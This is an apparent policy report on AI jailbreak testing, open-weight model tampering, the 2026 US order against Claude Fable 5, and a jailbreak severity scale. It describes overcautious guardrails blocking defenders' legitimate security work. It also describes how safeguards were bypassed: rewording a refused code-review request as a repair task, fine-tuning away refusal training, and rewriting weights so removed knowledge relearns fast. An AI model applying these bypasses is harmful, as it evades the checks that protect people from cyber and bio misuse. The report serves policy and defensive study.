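The developer usually writes the safety case because it has the data, so it also chooses which threats to consider and what to assume. Reviewers need enough access to test those choices, because a careful and complete safety case may still address the wrong risks.

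### Why testers disagree

Two competent testers got opposite results for GPT-5.5. The UK institute found a universal cybersecurity jailbreak in six hours, whereas FAR.AI found none with 1,500 techniques. The institute's red-teamers developed an attack specifically for this model, while FAR.AI used combinations prepared in advance. OpenAI also changed the safeguards between the two tests, so it's impossible to tell how much of the difference came from better defences rather than the testing method.

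Testers may also have access to different versions of a model. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of one underlying model with several sets of safeguards. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, while versions with the full production safeguards always refused them. A tester who saw only the production version would have missed that its protection on this task depended almost entirely on the classifiers. After SecureBio reported the early version's low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests.

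SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and updated versions on 6 November, and delivered its final report a week later. This schedule left little time for slow, adaptive attacks. Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses to 542 biology prompts and notes that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most scores were stable from early October to early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

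Measures of jailbreak success also differ in their thresholds. A technique that worked on 70% of requests would raise a per-attempt success rate, but FAR.AI would not count it as a universal jailbreak, even though an attacker who needed ten answers would get about seven. The type of task matters too. FAR.AI sent single messages, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, while the institute's attack on GPT-5.5 also worked when the model carried out long tasks. Long tasks are probably the better test for cyberattacks, because an intrusion takes many actions and a model that only answers questions leaves most of the work to the user.

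### What a regulator could require

A minimum standard is the best candidate for a legal duty based on outcomes. A rule could require that no jailbreak technique in an official collection work on more than a set share of harmful requests in a domain. Developers already run models that would meet a reasonable version of this rule. They could game it by training on the collection, by refusing nearly everything, or by strengthening the safeguards for accounts they recognise as the regulator's. Volkswagen did something similar when it built cars that detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions during them. The regulator would need to renew the collection, keep part of it secret, measure how often models refuse harmless requests, and test through ordinary accounts before and after release.

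The time experts take to break a model would be a poor pass mark. Suppose that a model had to withstand 40 hours of expert attack, and that the time needed to find a jailbreak varies like the waiting time for a random event. A model that takes 20 hours to break on average would pass about 14% of the time, and one that takes 100 hours would fail about a third of the time. A fairer rule would require developers only to give independent red-teamers a set amount of time and access and to publish the findings. A developer could weaken such a test by choosing inexperienced testers, supplying a narrow set of requests or granting access just before launch, so the regulator should make those choices.

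Dollar costs are useful for comparing models tested with the same tools in the same month. They are flawed as a legal threshold because the formula multiplies by the price of an attempt, so a developer could double its measured robustness by doubling its prices. Counting attempts, or using one standard price for all models, would remove the incentive to raise prices. The threshold would still need regular revision as attack software improves.

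A regulator could require a safety case for the most capable models, but could not reduce it to a number. Developers could game the safety case by making optimistic assumptions about who will attack and how soon they will give up. To counter this, the regulator could make developers state in advance what evidence would invalidate the safety case, such as a universal jailbreak found in under ten hours, and what they would then do with the model.

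## Restrictions on models whose weights can be downloaded

A developer can still fix a hosted model that fails a safeguard test. But anyone who has copied an open-weight model can run the old version on a private machine or a rented server for as long as they like.

### What survives a download

Someone who runs a model privately sends the developer nothing, so the developer can't run a safety classifier on their requests, log them or ban the user. A developer could include a classifier in the download, but the user could leave it switched off. A fix for a new jailbreak reaches only people who choose to install it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights gives up these options permanently.

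Refusal training survives downloading because it is part of the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can reverse it with further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that this kind of late training usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact. Removing the wrapper is quick because the model has nothing new to learn. A company can even remove it by accident when training a model on its own harmless documents.

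Refusals in open models can also be weak before anyone modifies the weights. When AISI tested two leading Chinese models on hacking tasks in 2026, refusals hardly hindered it. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a FAR.AI test in which the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, but with up to 99.4% under attack.

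### Training that resists modification

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are hard to train away. One of the best-performing methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful subjects. In simplified form, the training minimises

$$c_1\max\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{old}}(x),h_{\text{new}}(x))\big)+c_2\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}(z)-h_{\text{new}}(z)\rVert$$

Here h is the model's internal activity before (old) and after (new) the change, x is a harmful text, z is a harmless one, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between the two terms. The cosine measures how similar the activity on harmful text is before and after the change, so minimising it disrupts how the model used to process such text. The distance term discourages changes in how the model handles harmless text. Latent adversarial training can strengthen the result by disturbing the model's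 internal activity to push it towards harmful answers and training it to behave well anyway.

These methods have not lasted long under further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that training consistently undid existing methods within several hundred steps, each of which adjusts the weights on a small batch of examples. In their own tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

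Results in this field are hard to compare because papers use different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that newer defences are also vulnerable, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode as training continues.

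### Models that never learned the material

If late training only hides knowledge, a developer might do better to keep it out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing material related to biological threats from a body of text and training language models from scratch on the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages because it contained hundreds of millions of documents. First, a simple program searched for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the main training data passed this test. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to delete, using an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more blocklisted words. This removed 8.42% of the documents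 from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage.

The filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless topics close to the dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that did not show the options together, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model.

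O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the circuit-breaking models withstood. Training on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each of these runs took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor. The researchers expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. That would use up most or all of a novice's $30,000, but a state could easily afford it.

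Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text used together. This weakness may matter less than it seems, since a person who already has the right passage needs less help from a model. It matters more if the model can search a large library and work out which passages are relevant.

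Many usage restrictions cover things a model can do without rare knowledge, such as writing abuse or fake reviews. Other researchers found that filtering toxic text out of the training data sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. If they are right, filtering can support a restriction on weapons but hardly one on harassment or spam.

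### What the follow-ups found

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) improves on the method by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. This preserved more useful knowledge for the same reduction in unwanted knowledge, and worked better on larger models. According to the paper, the trend might reverse for very large models, which could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through.

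Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) posed a more serious challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rewrote the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model in a different form that gives the same answers. In short retraining runs, this version learned the removed material about as fast as the unfiltered model did. On questions kept out of the retraining, it scored 54%, compared with 45% for the filtered model in its original form and 60% for the unfiltered model. With three runs each, the gap between 54% and 60% could be due to chance.

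Rosati and colleagues also proved that no measure of how much a model knows at release can by itself guarantee slow relearning. Their proof includes an artificial model that shows no knowledge of the forbidden answers but learns them in a single step. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to modification. Their runs lasted only 293 steps, compared with 10,000 for O'Brien and colleagues, so whether filtering has a long-run advantage remains open. They don't dispute that a filtered model knows less at release, which still protects against people who never retrain it.

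Rosati and colleagues made an unfiltered model slower to retrain than a filtered one without removing any knowledge from it. A developer could do the same to pass an official test, so a regulator would have to try several methods of retraining.

Hacking skills are harder to filter out than biology knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit skills closely tied to useful ones, with offensive and defensive cybersecurity as its example. Moonshot has since removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed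 twice as often as that version but still beat its predecessor.

The timing of the filter may explain part of this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Unless Moonshot had already filtered K3's original training data, the new filter could not remove what K3 had already learned from that data.

### How far behind open models are

*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag of these models behind the best hosted models at four months in May 2026. For hacking skills, it found a lag of six to seven months in October. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

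Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lag hosted ones by four to six months where the questions are public, but by eight to ten months where they are secret. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for new tasks. The lag also grows when a hosted model suddenly improves. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best US models reached 28.5.

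### Do strict rules for hosted models only buy time?

With open models six months behind hosted ones, safeguards on a hosted model restrict access to a given level of capability for only about six months, however strong they are. After that, anyone who is refused can download an open model with the same capability. The substitution argument against strict rules for hosted models is that they burden legitimate users permanently but stop criminals only briefly. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, similarly presents the popularity of Chinese open models as showing the limits of safeguards that developers control.

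The arithmetic is right, but six months can be valuable. AISI calls the lag "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best hosted models to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. Each new hosted model starts another period of protection, as long as open models stay behind. But the lag helps only if defenders use it. Epoch AI found that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Preparation is harder still in biology, because software updates can't protect people from a new pathogen.

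Many misusers also don't switch to open models. The state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude, although capable open models were already available. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* begins with a disclosure from September 2026 that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. Hosted models can be more expensive than open ones. One of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 on either of two Claude models, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Habit, convenience and better results are more likely than price to keep such people on hosted models, but the advantage in results shrinks as open models catch up.

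The argument also depends on the assumption that open models will be released, but governments can regulate that too. If they did, a dangerous capability could take much longer than six months to become freely available.

### What open release offers

Restricting the release of weights would deprive legitimate users of several benefits. A law firm that cannot let Anthropic store its documents for 30 days can run an open model without sending them to anyone. If Claude Fable 5 blocks a security engineer's penetration tests, the engineer can do the work with an open model. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Users of an open model also needn't worry that a developer or a government will suddenly withdraw it.

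Safety research benefits as well. Rosati and colleagues could check the claims in *Deep Ignorance* only because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models.

The broadest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that this is the clearest case for them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the article. The article also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the US to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours more caution. Both have commercial interests in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones.

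Most of these benefits don't depend on the most dangerous capabilities. A law firm, for example, loses nothing if its model can't answer questions about virology. Security work is the difficult exception, because defenders need much the same skills as attackers.

### What a law can reach

A law can require testing before release. Testers should remove the model's refusals, retrain it within a stated budget and measure what it can then do. The tests for hosted models measure resistance to jailbreaks, which offers little protection when users can retrain the model. Requiring a model to resist every modification would amount to a ban on releasing capable models. A developer could comply with a limit on the abilities measured after retraining, because compliance would not depend on the model refusing requests.

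If the result is too high, a law can require the developer to withhold the weights or delay their release until defenders have prepared. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service first and promised the weights by 4 November, eleven days after the announcement. A longer interval would let outsiders test a model while the developer could still change it. Moonshot also says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. This would be too weak as a legal standard if the frontier includes hosted models, because a developer could then publish a model as capable as the best hosted one without any of its safeguards.

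Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle, because the leading open models are Chinese and a US or European rule on release would mostly bind developers who are behind. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Publishing weights for the whole world to download could count as an export, but it is unclear from AsiaOne's report whether the draft would cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

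Governments can also set conditions for companies that run open models for paying customers. Many users need such a company because the largest models don't fit on a home computer. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 1.5 terabytes of memory. A law could require hosting companies to use classifiers, check identities and keep logs, much as the developer of a hosted model does. It would not reach people who have enough hardware of their own or use a host in a country without such rules. It would also restrict access to any given capability only temporarily, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier models within a year.

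Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no law can recall the copies. A court can order a website to take the model down, which would make it harder for newcomers to find, but people who already have the files can keep using and sharing them. If testers discover a dangerous capability after release, a government can do little except warn the people at risk and help them prepare.

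## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline within hours because of a reported jailbreak. A government can do this to a hosted model, but it cannot recall an open-weight one. The case is an imperfect test of a no-bypass rule, because officials had other worries about Anthropic's models and changed their demands during the dispute.

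### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and that the government had not objected. But FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had made clear that the release would be the first test of an executive order, signed on 2 June, on voluntary government testing of advanced models.

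Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the news then reached the White House almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

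The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An administration official said the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and cited a national security threat without explaining it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone at about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

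An order aimed at foreigners therefore cut off American customers too, including the vetted defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws. Reaction abroad focused more on dependence on American companies than on jailbreaks. British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

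### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and once helped renegotiate the international export rules on hacking software, read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request. Her article *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but accepted a differently worded request for ordinary repairs. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

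In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. In its account of 30 June, the company added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Officials described a far more serious problem, telling FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The public evidence doesn't support this. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable 5.

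These retests show that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but not what the same wording would have produced on harder code, where Fable 5's greater skill would matter. Testing that would mean trying the technique on flaws that weaker models miss, and Anthropic's announcement reports no such test. The company's claim that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models is therefore well supported for Amazon's results, but less so for the technique itself.

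### The case for the order

Officials could justify the order with Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public. Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model with safeguards, so if the safeguards fail, the public has access to the dangerous model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this argument in a post on X that *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026) reprints. He wrote that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and asked for regulation, so it was responsible for patching any vulnerability, "big or small". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after Amodei refused.

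There is also a reasonable argument for acting before the facts were clear. Officials had heard from six companies within a day, and there was no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. If testers could find one bypass within two days, others might find worse ones. A government can reverse a shutdown but not a successful attack on a bank. Axios's first report on the order, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, cites an official who said the model had to stay locked down only until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This resembles AISI's argument that a delay gives defenders time to prepare.

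The order was poorly designed for that purpose. It restricted foreigners, although an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. It also took Mythos 5 away from the people who were supposed to be preparing. And if Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep those abilities from attackers.

The jailbreak may not have been the main reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Trust between the administration and Anthropic had also suffered that spring. The administration had approved 111 organisations to use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic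 said it quickly cut off a telecommunications customer when the government asked.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a further suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. Some critics suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, but Sacks denied any connection.

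Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). If his account and the report about the NSA are accurate, Fable 5 might have faced controls even without a known jailbreak. The order would then be weaker evidence of how a government would enforce a no-bypass rule.

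### The case against it

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic objected that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release a new one. This is literally true, since testers have found a bypass in every system they have examined. Anthropic had said at launch that it did not expect perfect resistance. Its defence in depth was meant to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

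The company accepted that the government could have the power to stop a release, but wanted that power to come from a statute with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

A rule against all bypasses also creates a bad incentive. Each additional prohibition gives testers another one to get past, so the easiest way for a developer to comply is to prohibit less. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked this repair work because the company keeps an unusually wide safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless. If Anthropic had allowed the work from the start, the same answers would have been normal use of the product, and there would have been no jailbreak to report.

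More than 80 security executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories used other frontier models for the same work every day. They also pointed out that Fable 5 blocked so much basic security work that people in the field joked about it on launch day.

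The letter is good evidence of how much defenders wanted the model back, but poor evidence of how serious the bypass was because, as Moussouris acknowledges, her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report. Her judgement is better evidence because she had read the report, though Anthropic chose to show it to her. She argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because defenders make the same requests when they repair code and test the repair.

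It's still unclear whether Anthropic refused to repair the bypass. Sacks said it did. A source close to the company told FOX Business that it never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details to act on. Both could be partly true if Anthropic declined to take the model down at once but was willing to work on a repair. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A pause of a few days might well have spared the company a much longer shutdown, but every later tester and competitor would also have learned that one minor finding is enough to take a model off the market.

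### From no bypass to one repair

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend. Officials seem to have wanted more than a fix for the reported technique. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that the government insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, and note that security experts know of no way to build them. The talks ended on 16 June without agreement. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a method for judging which future jailbreaks were seriously dangerous. Including such a method implies that both sides expected more jailbreaks.

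On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for trusted partners. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet it returned four days before the government cleared Fable 5. For Mythos 5, officials were evidently relying on who the users were, not on how well the model resisted jailbreaks.

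Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's own measurement, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, but the company says it is not enough to help an attacker.

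Even for this one technique, the repair doesn't meet a no-bypass standard, because repeated attempts could still get past the classifier. The 99% figure also doesn't cover other techniques, including close variations on the one Amazon reported.

The fix made the model worse for ordinary users, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This partly supports Moussouris's prediction that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, but she was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the behaviour at all.

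The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce's experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led Commerce to act. When a member of Congress asked in July whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessing models was CAISI's job.

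The rest of the settlement consisted of promises. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for its current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic was more specific:

- It would give government testers early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around it.
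- It would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry, including a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

Anthropic could keep all of these promises while its model still had undiscovered jailbreaks. The government began with something close to an outcome duty but accepted one repair and a set of process duties. It did not get proof that the model had no jailbreaks, and Anthropic could not have provided it.

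Under the settlement, however, Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the exact terms of the commitments remain secret. A developer in this position can't predict whether the next minor jailbreak will lead to another shutdown.

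### Is access to a model an export?

The government based the order on export law, and its legal basis is still in dispute. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never used one to cut off every foreign national. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the letter did not mention cybersecurity.

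Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the authorities the letter cited. One is a regulation about military-intelligence uses by users from only certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals. It also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A more basic problem is whether anyone exported anything. When a company in the US shows controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law can treat this as an export to the foreigner's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But the company must release technology or source code. Users of Fable 5 send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's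 case is stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

Commerce could reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model through distillation, which Anthropic has often warned about. The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make a chatbot's answers a controlled release when it doesn't make a finished program one.

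Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the export statute requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the type of letter Commerce had used did not need one. A legal-technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

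Doubts about the order's legality made little practical difference. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied within five hours, though it publicly disagreed with the order. Few companies would risk prosecution to test whether such an order is legal, so the government can probably use the same method again even if its legal position is weak.

### After the models returned

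Other developers noticed the order against Fable 5. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, after a request from the government, according to Spencer Fane. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. The executive order expressly rejects mandatory licensing, but developers have strong reasons to volunteer after watching a competitor lose its best product for more than two weeks.

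This may give officials earlier access to dangerous models, which is valuable, but it could also make developers and testers less candid. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government. The risk is real because the shutdown began after a competent tester found a weakness within days and reported it to the developer, as a regulator should want testers to do.

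Security workers kept complaining about the filters. In a later post, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and called for much broader access. Anthropic's August retraining, which sharply reduced the number of questions wrongly blocked, covered biology but not cybersecurity.

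## Rating, reporting and repairing jailbreaks

When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic and the government had no common way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, according to Quartz (2026). In early July, Anthropic published a first version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Testers will keep finding bypasses, so developers need a scale like this to decide which to repair first, and governments need one to decide when to step in.

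### Anthropic's severity scale

The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners and other AI models. The top score of 4 goes to output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, and that could do severe harm. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
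- Breadth is the range of targets, tasks and types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

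The reviewer adds up the scores, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Mitchell reports two of the company's examples, one for each end of the scale, in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026). A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A prompt that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

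If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy and well known it is. Otherwise the axes can offset each other, so a powerful technique that is hard to find may get the same rating as a weaker one that everybody has. The rating can also rise suddenly if someone publishes a confidential technique, even though the model hasn't changed.

The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no way to repair it soon; or it becomes much worse when combined with another known jailbreak. A developer could still keep the level down by choosing low scores on the four axes.

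Anthropic's main worked example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used by Java applications around the world. Researchers discovered it in December 2021, and NIST rated its severity 10 out of 10 (Beraud, 2024). If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If the technique could find nothing else, its breadth would have been zero, but reviewers could have raised the level because the flaw was so dangerous. A jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell today is CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw and there is no capability gain.

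Under this rule, nobody would need to withdraw a model for doing what any scanner can do. But if one company released a capable model with poor safeguards, the rule would also lower the severity ratings of similar jailbreaks of every other company's models, without making anyone safer.

The score also depends heavily on which targets the testers choose. Amazon's bypass would probably score at or near zero, since much weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit code. The same wording might have scored much higher on code whose flaws only Fable 5 could find. A reviewer should therefore try a technique on hard targets before concluding that the gain is zero.

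### Other ways to rate the same jailbreak

CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on 26 June. Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth, but is highest for a technique that works across several fields, such as hacking and biology. "Unlocks" measures the danger of what the model provides, and is low for capabilities that people already have. Diffusion ranges from a method known to one sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can copy.

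CNAS's last axis, depth, separates a jailbreak that works for a single exchange from one that keeps working through a long conversation or a task the model carries out itself. Anthropic's scale has no direct counterpart. The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 in hours but needed days to extend it to tasks with many steps. Since an intrusion takes many steps, the extended version is much more useful to a hacker.

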